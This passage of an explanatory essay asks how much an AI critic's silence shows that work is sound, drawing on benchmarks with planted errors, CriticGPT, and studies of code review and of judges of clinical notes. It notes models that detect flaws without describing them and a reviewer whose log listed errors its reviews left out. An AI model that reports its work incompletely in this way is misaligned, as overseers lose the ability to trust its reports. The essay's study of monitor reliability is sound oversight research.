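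With only 100 errors, the top score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and more if errors in the same paper tend to be missed together. The order of systems with neighbouring scores is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors. The rankings by comments and by errors caught differ only in the order of the top two systems. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that Reviewer3 did badly in their test because it makes only five to ten comments on a paper. Here it averaged more than 12 comments on papers with ten planted errors each and still missed 70 of the 100, so making too few comments is a weaker explanation for its poor performance.

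The extra comments may include false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The calculations below assume no false alarms, which makes silence look as informative as it could be.

Litvak also ran the general-purpose models on the papers three times, and the reruns found no further errors. A second or third report of no flaw from the same model therefore added nothing to the first. Litvak did not vary the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, so more varied reruns might find more errors.

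### Different critics, the same misses

Pooling different systems helped much more than rerunning one. The best single system caught 71 errors, the general-purpose models together caught 91, and all the systems together caught 93. Refine.ink added more to the best single system than any other did, but it cost about $50 a paper against 30 cents. The two commercial tools together found only two errors that the general-purpose models all missed.

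Litvak describes the models as surprisingly uncorrelated in the errors they catch, but all eleven systems in the table missed the same seven of the hundred errors, far more than if they had missed errors independently. In that case, the chance that all eleven would miss a given error would be the product of their miss rates, 0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 and so on up to 0.70. This is about 0.00015, or 0.015 errors in a hundred. Litvak also ran a few configurations that the table leaves out, and including them would make the predicted number even smaller.

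Part of the gap arises because the table lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 twice each and includes three Claude models. A fairer test keeps only the best model from each developer (GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the two commercial tools. If these five critics were independent, their miss rates would predict two errors missed by all five. All five missed at least seven, which independent critics would do in about one test in 200. The commercial tools may run on the same developers' models, but a more general explanation is that some errors are hard for every critic, whoever trained it.

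This matters when someone cites several critics' agreement as a reason to trust a piece of work. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort missed 29 errors, and all ten other systems also missed the same seven of those 29, or 24%. If their misses had been independent, all ten would have missed only about 1 in 1,900 of those errors. Ten more reports of no flaw therefore gave about as much evidence as one such report from an independent critic with 76% recall.

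Suppose an overseer starts with a 30% chance that a paper contains a particular flaw, drawn from the same mix as the planted ones. If GPT-5.5 doesn't mention it, the chance falls to 11%. If none of the eleven systems mentions it, the chance falls to about 3%. Multiplying the miss rates, as if the systems missed flaws independently, would put it below 0.01%.

Critics can flag very different paragraphs and still miss the same flaws. Nguyen and colleagues compared the paragraphs that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a pool of cheaper models flagged when each ran inside the same review system. All three flagged about 32% of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. This low overlap doesn't show that they miss different flaws, because it measures only shared complaints, some of which may be groundless, and leaves out flawed paragraphs that none of them flagged. The same problem arises when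 several coding agents agree that a program has no bug.

In that comparison, human reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs than the AI systems did. Adding a person to the pool may therefore help more than adding another model, though only a test with known errors could show whether the person finds errors the models miss.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

When nobody knows how many errors a work contains, the overlap between the errors two reviewers find can give an estimate. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a third of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

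Suppose reviewer A finds 60 errors, reviewer B finds 57, and 38 of these are the same. B found 38 of A's 60, or 63%. If B also found 63% of all the errors, the total is 60 × 57 / 38, or 90. The two reviewers found 79 different errors between them, which leaves about 11 that neither found.

The calculation works only if B is as likely to catch an error that A missed as one that A caught. This isn't true when some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose a work has 50 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 50 errors, 34 of which the other also finds. The formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors. Together the reviewers have found 66, which would leave about eight, but 34 actually remain.

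Reviewers with different specialities cause the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high, because they find few of the same flaws. Litvak found Refine.ink strong on study design, statistics and internal consistency, but weak on causal inference and on whether a paper reported everything it should. Pairing it with a critic that has the opposite strengths would inflate the estimate. False alarms also inflate it, because two critics rarely invent the same flaw. If A and B each add ten groundless complaints, the estimate rises from 90 to about 123.

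Errors that no critic can catch are a worse problem, because they don't affect the counts. If two critics worked independently on the 93 errors that at least one system caught, capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 93, whether the papers also contained seven uncatchable errors or 200. Versions for several reviewers can allow for errors of different difficulty, but they still count only errors that have some chance of being found. Litvak has published the systems' outputs, so anyone can apply these methods to the planted errors and compare the estimate with the true total of 100.

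Litvak runs into the same limit when considering how common each type of error is in real papers. The benchmark spreads its errors evenly over the categories, and nobody knows the real distribution. One could estimate it by running the critics on real papers, counting the errors they find of each type, and dividing by the share of that type they catch in tests. If critics catch 10% of some type, for every error they find there are probably ten in total. This gives no estimate for a type they never catch, and Litvak concludes that the method probably won't work yet.

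The results could change considerably with the mix of errors found in real papers. The seven errors that every system missed are 7% of the test. If errors like them made up 30% of the flaws in real papers, and the pool caught everything else, its recall would be 70% instead of 93%. All ten papers report empirical psychology, and Litvak cautions that the results may not hold in other fields.

### Why missing text is hard to notice

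All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. Litvak had removed from one paper the disclosures about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan before collecting the data) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system flagged their absence. Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so we can't calculate a miss rate for omissions. If there were 30, for example, the whole pool would have missed 23% of them.

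Models have trouble identifying missing text even when they are given the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. The study scored each list by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only when the list is exactly right. The best model averaged 71%, and no model scored above 40% on the software changes, although a simple file-comparison program would get everything right.

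Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three of the models by inserting lines from Harry Potter books at the same rate. The models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on software. Their scores were 57% lower on average when they had to find deletions.

Their explanation concerns attention, which current language models use to draw on other parts of a text as they process each word. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one, because a deleted line has no position in the text. As evidence, they report that marking each deletion with "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on software from 36% to 65%. But the marker would help any reader by giving away the location of every gap, so the experiment shows that location matters, not that attention is the cause. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably score higher. But Litvak's systems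 were newer and had a harder task, because they saw only the altered paper.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on how a model works. The researchers planted either a wrong entry or an omission in answer keys (lists of acceptable answers) and asked models to review them. The models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as omissions. A reviewer can test a wrong entry because it is on the page, but has to come up with a missing entry to notice that it's missing, which is the same work as writing the key.

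The gap shrinks after accounting for false alarms. On keys with a mechanically checkable answer, the models' detection rate exceeded their false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for wrong entries and by nine for omissions. The nine-point difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### AI judges of clinical notes

Omissions are especially common in notes written by AI scribes, which draft the record of a medical consultation from its audio. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the scribes' errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which cites these audits, tested whether a second model can find such omissions by checking the note against the transcript.

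They built 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error, and tested the judges on 495 of them. Of those 495 copies, 293 had a fact removed and 202 had one added or altered. Removing a fact was hard because clinical notes repeat information. A panel of models rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

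Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, varying whether they told the judge to check accuracy alone or completeness too, whether they asked for a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they asked once or eight times. They measured how often the judge rated the flawed note below the complete version, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 50%. The designs scored between 79% and 94% for added or altered facts and between 50% and 63% for omissions.

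An overseer normally has only one note and no complete version to compare it with. In that situation, the design that ranked the pairs best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. The likelihood ratio of its silence is 0.917/0.935, or 0.98, so it provides almost no evidence that nothing is missing.

The eight designs already included three of the five remedies that Fox and colleagues tried. Telling the judge to check completeness made it flag more of the notes with omissions, but also more of the complete ones. Asking it for a score made it flag fewer notes of both kinds. Asking it eight times improved the ranking of pairs by about four percentage points.

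As a fourth remedy, Fox and colleagues reworded the prompt of a judge they already used in production. Deleting the prompt's statement that omissions were not errors didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 12.1%. They still count this as a failure because they consider a false-alarm rate above 10% unusable. A hospital that could tolerate 12% might disagree, though the judge would still miss about three quarters of the notes with omissions.

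For the fifth remedy, Fox and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that scored best. The gains disappeared on notes the program had not used. But the judges were not allowed to reason before answering during this search. One prompt from the search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. That prompt became their most sensitive usable detector when they later let the judge reason first.

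They had also built a multi-step system on the same principle. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another grades how serious it would be to omit each one, and a judge then checks the note for each fact. The system flags a note if any critical fact is missing and names the fact. Both methods check for specific things rather than for omissions in general.

| Judge | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes | Chance of an omission after silence, starting from 30% |
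|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 26.7% |
| Production judge, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% | 26.6% |
| Multi-step system that lists and checks facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | 24.9% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 22.4% |

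Even when the best method flags nothing, most of the original doubt remains. The two list-based methods are much more useful when they flag a note, because they rarely flag complete ones. They did worst when Fox and colleagues had removed a fact's main statement but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. The multi-step system caught none of these 57 cases, and the single prompt caught four.

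The results also vary with the model and the notes. A simple scored judge that Fox and colleagues ran on a Gemini model flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of complete notes, though omissions were still much harder for it to detect than added or altered facts. On 261 real notes from commercial scribes, the list-based methods flagged far more of the notes with known omissions. They also flagged 22% and 44% of the notes in which earlier checks had found no problem, though some of those probably did have omissions.

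A judge of clinical notes can take its list of facts from the transcript. A reviewer of a psychology paper has no such record, but a journal's reporting requirements could supply part of a list. An overseer could then ask the critic directly, for example, "Does the paper state whether the study was pre-registered?" The list wouldn't help with a missing step peculiar to one study, because nobody would have thought to include it.

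### How people compare

Physicians, unlike the AI judges, don't seem to miss omissions more often than factual errors. Fox and colleagues report an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. The task and texts differed from those in the clinical-notes test, so the comparison with AI judges is only rough.

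Lay readers do miss omissions more often than contradictions or invented details. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers an AI model's reasoning about a moral scenario and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. The workers answered yes for 69% of the explanations with a planted contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of the sound ones. If an explanation has a 30% chance of containing a contradiction, that chance falls to about 14% when a reader reports no error. For a missing step, the same 30% falls only to about 24%.

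The contrast with the physicians may come from expertise. A physician knows what a message to a patient should contain and can check for it, while someone reading an unfamiliar argument has no list of the steps it needs. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Even clinicians who had the source document beside them found only 50.4% of the omissions in another study that Fox and colleagues cite.

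## CriticGPT and bugs inserted in code

OpenAI was the first to test trained code critics by planting errors in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to critique ChatGPT's code.

OpenAI wanted such a critic because it trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. If the raters overlook a bug, training can reward it.

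### How contractors inserted the bugs

Contractors took ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, mostly in Python, and inserted subtle bugs. They then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, the original function made a list of n separate empty lists. The altered version made a list of n references to the same empty list, so changing one would change them all.

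Contractors also ran an existing AI critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. If the runs are independent, a bug the critic catches 90% of the time has a 27% chance of passing this check, and one it catches half the time has an 88% chance. The check therefore favoured harder-to-catch bugs, although OpenAI didn't enforce it strictly.

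The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by AI models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained petty complaints or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

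Someone judging a critique of unaltered code has to work out what it missed, which is as hard as reviewing the code. A contractor who has inserted a bug knows one thing the critique should contain and can tell if it is missing. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics that OpenAI trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

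### Bugs caught and missed

OpenAI held some of the inserted bugs back from training. ChatGPT caught many more of these than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught even more. McAleese and colleagues show the three rates in a bar chart without exact figures. They estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT.

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute their poor results mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could have outperformed the models. But these contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, so the result suggests that a rater finding no bugs was weak evidence that an answer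 had no subtle ones.

The ranking of the models is out of date. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs. According to the paper, the CriticGPT research was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment.

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on natural errors, using code that ChatGPT had written and a rater had marked down for a clear problem. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 62.8% of comparisons (95% interval roughly 58% to 67%) and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. These percentages measure preference, not recall. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer petty complaints and invented bugs. Having fewer of these makes a critique more useful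 but doesn't change how many real bugs it finds.

People had already found every bug in this natural set, and these bugs were easier to catch and less severe than the inserted ones. Neither set contains natural bugs that no rater noticed, which are the bugs an overseer relying on a critic's silence needs to know about.

CriticGPT was trained on bugs that contractors inserted into code, and McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to omit many types of error the contractors rarely inserted. Its advantage over ChatGPT was also greater on inserted bugs than on natural ones. Any critic trained on planted errors could likewise learn to omit the kinds of flaw that people neglect to plant.

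### Harder and longer programs

One experiment used difficult competitive programming problems, with test suites to check whether solutions worked. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. The critiques didn't significantly help them.

An early version of the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the failing solutions, so its silence about them didn't help distinguish correct code from buggy code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had to sample ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to problems this hard, while the critic had one attempt at each critique.

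The paper lists several other limitations. The programs were short, each fit in one file, and none of the tests covered bugs spread across many lines. The inserted bugs differed considerably from ChatGPT's natural errors, and CriticGPT still invented bugs at a high rate. Both main test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so they don't provide the false-alarm rate needed to calculate the likelihood ratio of CriticGPT's silence.

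### Adjusting how much a critic reports

CriticGPT's critiques consist of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment. To get longer critiques, OpenAI used a method called Force Sampling Beam Search, which forces the model to quote and comment on further passages. It samples 28 critiques or partial critiques for each answer and selects the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

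Suppose critique A has two comments and a score of 1.0, while critique B has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1 per comment, A wins 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, B wins 1.9 to 1.6. If only B mentions a certain bug, an overseer who receives A won't be told about it, even though the same model wrote both critiques of the same code.

At the standard setting, CriticGPT averaged four comments per answer. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and petty complaints. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for training ChatGPT.

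The table uses invented rates to show how the setting changes what an overseer can conclude about one passage of code. The passage has a 30% chance of containing a bug. Any complaint about the passage counts, even if the explanation is wrong.

| Setting | Buggy passages flagged | Sound passages flagged | Chance of a bug after silence | Chance of a bug after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few comments | 50% | 5% | 18% | 81% |
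| Moderate | 75% | 15% | 11% | 68% |
| Many comments | 90% | 40% | 7% | 49% |

As the critic comments more, its silence becomes stronger evidence that a passage is sound, and its complaints become weaker evidence of a bug. Silence also becomes rarer, falling from about 82% of passages to 45%. Silence does not become stronger evidence if the extra comments fall at the same rate on the buggy and sound passages that the critic had not already commented on.

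The setting that suits a programmer may not suit someone who wants to rely on silence. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in their reviewer because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want comments for which this quantity is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose fixing a bug saves 10 units, checking a comment uses 1 and a false alarm wastes another 2. A comment is then worth making only if it has more than a 25% chance of being right, so a reviewer using this rule would say nothing about a bug it considered 20% likely. If the bug were a security flaw and fixing it saved 100 units, the threshold would drop to about 3%. The reviewer's silence is therefore consistent with a much higher chance of a minor bug than of a serious one, provided that its estimates are accurate.

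For automated checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance, catching as many mistakes as possible even if that means more false alarms. A clean result from such a check would be better evidence of sound code than one from a reviewer tuned to avoid bothering programmers. In a talk with the same title as the article, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz notes that people have nevertheless started to rely on the deployed reviewer's approval as verification.

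### People working with the critic

OpenAI also tested contractors working with CriticGPT. They received a review form pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, but no more so than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than unaided contractors' critiques. On natural bugs, other contractors preferred the aided critiques to unaided ones 60.4% of the time, close to the figure for CriticGPT alone.

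For a given number of invented bugs, the teams were more comprehensive than any setting of the critic alone, mostly because contractors filtered the critic's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. A team that works this way will miss most of what its critic misses. If the critic finds 70% of bugs and the contractor then finds a tenth of the rest, the team finds 73%. If the contractor had instead searched independently and found 40% of all bugs, the two together would have found 82%. McAleese and colleagues didn't measure whether the filled-in comments made contractors search less, but an overseer shouldn't count a team's clean report as two separate searches.

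Filtering can also remove real bugs from the report. Trębacz recalls that she several times dismissed the later reviewer's comments on her own code, then found after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. A contractor with less time, reviewing someone else's code, could easily delete such a comment, and the final report would omit a bug that the critic had found.

### Errors in answers that people had rated flawless

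OpenAI had already accepted training answers as valid when a human rater found no flaw in them. McAleese and colleagues took a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless" and had CriticGPT critique each one without the search method. Most of the answers weren't about code, the subject CriticGPT was trained on. When it identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In total, CriticGPT identified hundreds of errors.

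An overlooked error does more damage here than in an ordinary review because the model may learn to repeat it. People could also think the "flawless" label means someone confirmed the work was correct, when it means only that one person found nothing wrong.

For comparison, other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without seeing a critique and gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so the two percentages have different denominators. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, the confirmed problems would be 6% of all answers, the same share that contractors found without a critique. If it flagged three quarters, they would be 18%. A better comparison would have had people review the same flagged answers with and without the critique.

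Some of the 24% may also be mistaken, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling errors after seeing an invented problem. The 6% probably understates the error rate, because a second rater with similar knowledge tends to overlook what the first one overlooked. If second raters catch a third of the errors that first raters miss, 18% of the "flawless" answers contain one. The contractors reviewed only flagged answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors remained in answers where neither the first rater nor CriticGPT found a problem.

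### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

CriticGPT's closest predecessor was a model that criticised summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They also asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-detect flaw. Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when shown eight of the model's critiques.

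Unaided readers found something to criticise in 54% of the summaries that the model had written itself, and assisted readers did so in 78%. If assisted readers criticised every summary that unaided readers did, they also criticised about half of the summaries in which unaided readers found nothing to criticise. However, many of the extra criticisms were minor. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged only 71% of assisted readers' criticisms of those summaries to be valid, about the same as for unaided readers.

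Saunders and colleagues made the model criticise every summary, even a perfect one, and separately estimate the probability that the summary had a flaw. This let them compare the flaws the model could detect with those it could describe.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) compares two ways of choosing the better of two answers to the same question. One method picked the answer the model rated less likely to have a flaw. The other had the model criticise both answers and picked the one whose criticism people judged less severe. On summaries, the probability estimates picked better answers than the critiques did, by about the same margin for small and large models. The paper concludes that the models detect some problems that they can't or don't put into words.

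The gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but on addition and multiple-choice reading questions the critiques did better than the probability estimates. A gap doesn't always mean that the critic is leaving out a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might predict a flaw because it recognises the writing style of someone whose summaries often have one. That prediction could be useful, but the model would have no specific flaw to report.

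An overseer who sees only the critique misses this information. If a critic names no flaw but separately puts the chance of one at 70%, its silence is a poor reason to accept the work. ProReviewer, a more recent system, had a similar problem: its log listed errors that its reviews omitted.

McAleese and colleagues looked for the gap in code by training separate models to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. So a low estimated chance of a flaw doesn't show that a critique would find nothing. They tentatively concluded that such predictions don't capture everything a model can detect, and left further study of the gap to later work.

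The 2022 models learned only by imitating human examples, so the gap may not be the same size in current critics. Later researchers have treated judging and describing as separate skills. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark for rating a critique as good whenever its verdict on the answer was correct, even if the critique was otherwise poor. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics in two stages to improve their verdicts and the usefulness of their feedback.

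## Bugs that maintainers later fixed: whether planted errors predict real ones

OpenAI's two main test sets left out natural bugs that nobody had noticed. Researchers can study such bugs by giving a critic an old copy of a program and checking whether it finds the bugs that people later found and fixed. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 open-source projects.

### Searching whole projects

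The researchers took a copy of each project as it stood on 1 January 2025, then went through the 13,254 changes that maintainers made over the next 18 months. Language models picked out the changes that fixed bugs and described each bug. Coding agents, which are models that can open files and run programs, checked that the bug was already in the copy. The final list has 2,457 bugs, or about 123 per project.

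Ten models searched the frozen copies without access to the internet or the projects' histories. Another model compared their findings with the list and counted a match if fixing one bug would also fix the other. In a hand-checked sample, about 99% of the matches it counted were correct, and it found about 98% of the true matches, so matching errors can't explain the low scores below.

Two of the models also audited each whole project in a single session and stopped early. Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 bugs across the 20 projects and GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65, or three or four per project. They found 0.6% and 0.9% of the bugs on the list, respectively. An overseer who fixed those three or four bugs and assumed the rest of the project was sound would have missed more than a hundred others per project, on average.

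Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects into 740 small sets of files and gave each set its own session, with a summary of the project and extracts from related code. Recall rose to 7.9% for Sonnet and 7.6% for Luna. Splitting the files with only a minimal prompt had already raised recall to 5.3% for Sonnet and 5.8% for Luna, so most of the gain came from making the agents look at all the code.

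| Model and reasoning effort | Findings | Recall | Findings that match the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% |

The best configuration still missed almost four fifths of the bugs. Recall depended mostly on how many findings an agent reported, with a correlation of 0.94. Every thousand findings added roughly two to three percentage points of recall, regardless of the model. Stronger models and more reasoning produced more findings, but those findings were no more likely to match bugs that maintainers later fixed.

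### Why most unmatched findings were still real

At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched the list. To check how many findings were false alarms, Paina and colleagues took 100 from each of nine models and had a panel of other models try to demonstrate each bug on realistic input. Excluding inconclusive cases, the panel confirmed 96% of the findings that matched the list and 84% of those that didn't.

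Most of the unmatched findings were therefore bugs that the maintainers hadn't fixed within 18 months. Paina and colleagues estimate from the rate of fixes that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs in the frozen copies within five to ten years. Even if an agent reported exactly those bugs, only 26% to 47% of its reports would match the current list.

The 84% may be a little too high. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, confirming 103, rejecting 34 and remaining unsure about 43. The panel had confirmed 35 of those 43. The researcher and the panel agreed on 93% of the findings that both decided, but that figure leaves out the cases the researcher found hard to judge.

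The number of bugs that nobody will ever fix is even less certain. Three curves that fitted the first 18 months reasonably well implied eventual totals of about 13,000, 15,000 and 748,000 fixes. Close to 100% of projects this size contain at least one bug, and a critic's silence could do little to lower the probability that a given project does, so an overseer can only usefully ask about a particular passage or type of bug.

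### Different types of bug

Paina and colleagues sorted the bugs into 33 types. The agents' findings resembled one another much more than they resembled the maintainers' fixes.

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled extreme value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No branch for a kind of input the program should support | 18.0% | 7.7% |
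| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Advertised feature that doesn't work | 4.7% | 2.6% |

Agents under-report several types of omission, but they over-report unhandled extreme values, which are also omissions. This may be because a reader can check how almost any function handles an empty list, whereas the entries a lookup table needs differ from program to program.

The maintainers also had information that the agents lacked, because users run software in many settings and complain when it fails, while the agents mainly read code. Of the bugs the maintainers fixed, 10.8% showed up only in a specific environment, such as one operating system or library version, compared with 4.7% for the agents. The share that showed up only when a person looked at the output or used the interface was 3.8% for the maintainers and 0.7% for the agents.

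Different models tended to miss the same bugs. Other models found 87% of the listed bugs that nine runs of Luna had all found, but only 5% of those that all nine had missed. So when nine Luna runs have not reported a bug, another model's failure to report it hardly changes the chance that it is present. Rerunning a model helped, unlike in Litvak's test on psychology papers. Five runs of Muse Spark together found 26.7% of the bugs, compared with 15.9% for a single run.

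### How far to trust the list

Some of the entries on the list aren't valid bugs. An agent reviewed all 2,457 and rejected 209. The researchers checked 100 by hand and rejected 12, while the agent rejected 17 of the same 100. The two agreed on only six rejections, so Paina and colleagues kept the whole list. If 12% of the entries were invalid and the best agent had matched none of them, its recall on valid bugs would be about 24%. If 23% were invalid, which counts every entry that either checker rejected, its recall would be 27% on the same assumption. Invalid entries therefore don't explain most of the misses.

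The list is incomplete, which matters less for recall than for precision. Agents were no more likely to find bugs that maintainers fixed early than those fixed late, so recall is probably similar for bugs that maintainers will fix in the next few years. Recall could be lower for bugs that nobody will ever notice.

Recall also varied widely between projects, from about 3% on sqlglot, which translates between database languages, to over 40% on liquidjs, which fills in web page templates. Sqlglot supplied 512 of the 2,457 bugs, and without it the best agent's recall would have been about 24%. On a project like sqlglot, an agent's failure to find a bug is almost no evidence that the code has none.

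### Reviewing one change at a time

Most code review covers a much smaller piece of work, the pull request, which is a proposed change that someone reviews before maintainers merge it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could review pull requests unattended. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, includes 1,000 pull requests that each introduced a bug, drawn from 98 public projects. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people reported the other half afterwards. The agents' instructions didn't mention that there was a bug.

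The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments in 79.6% of the cases where a reviewer had caught it and 64.2% of the cases where reviewers had missed it. Yang and colleagues emphasise the average, 71.9%. But for a change that people have already reviewed and approved, 64.2% is the better estimate of the agent's recall, because any bug left in it is one they missed.

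GPT-5.6 Luna took both this test and PROBE at the same reasoning effort. In this test it found 47.8% of the bugs that had got past reviewers, and in PROBE it found 17.3% of the bugs. One likely reason for the difference is the amount of code. The median pull request in this test changed 189 lines, while the projects in PROBE averaged 57,000 lines.

The way Yang and colleagues selected bugs may also have raised recall. They traced each late-reported bug to its pull request by finding who last edited the lines that the fix changed or deleted. A fix that only adds code has no such lines, so bugs that consist of missing code, which agents under-reported in PROBE, were probably less likely to get into this half of the benchmark.

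When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Across the leading models, 95.6% of runs opened the file containing the bug, 80.2% commented on that file, and 56.2% identified the bug. So in about a quarter of runs, the review discussed the faulty file without mentioning the bug. Comments on a file suggest that the agent read it, but they don't show that it understood the faulty code.

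*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows much lower recall on 174 pull requests from Python projects, each containing a bug that someone later reported. The best of the nine systems tested used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and found about 33% of the bugs. These models saw the change and its description but couldn't explore the project. In CRBugBench, GPT-5-mini could explore the project, and it found 33.4% of the bugs that had got past reviewers. The newer models in CRBugBench therefore probably explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks' best results.

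The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although three language-model judges rated an average of 78.0% of its comments as useful. The judges' usefulness ratings ranged from 58% to 98%, but their estimates of the share of bugs it found were within about a percentage point of one another. A team that tried the tool and liked its comments would have no reason to suspect that it missed so many bugs.

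The first version of *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) concluded that pressing an agent to find more bugs also adds noise. In the second version, telling the models to reread the code change and look for what they had missed raised both recall and the share of useful comments for all four models tested. An overseer can therefore sometimes make a critic's silence more informative without lowering the share of useful comments.

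### When a reviewer praises the flaw

Agents did worst on instruction files, the documents that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) had three agents review changes to such files, about which human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns. Codex raised 1.3% of those concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they raised 6.9%.

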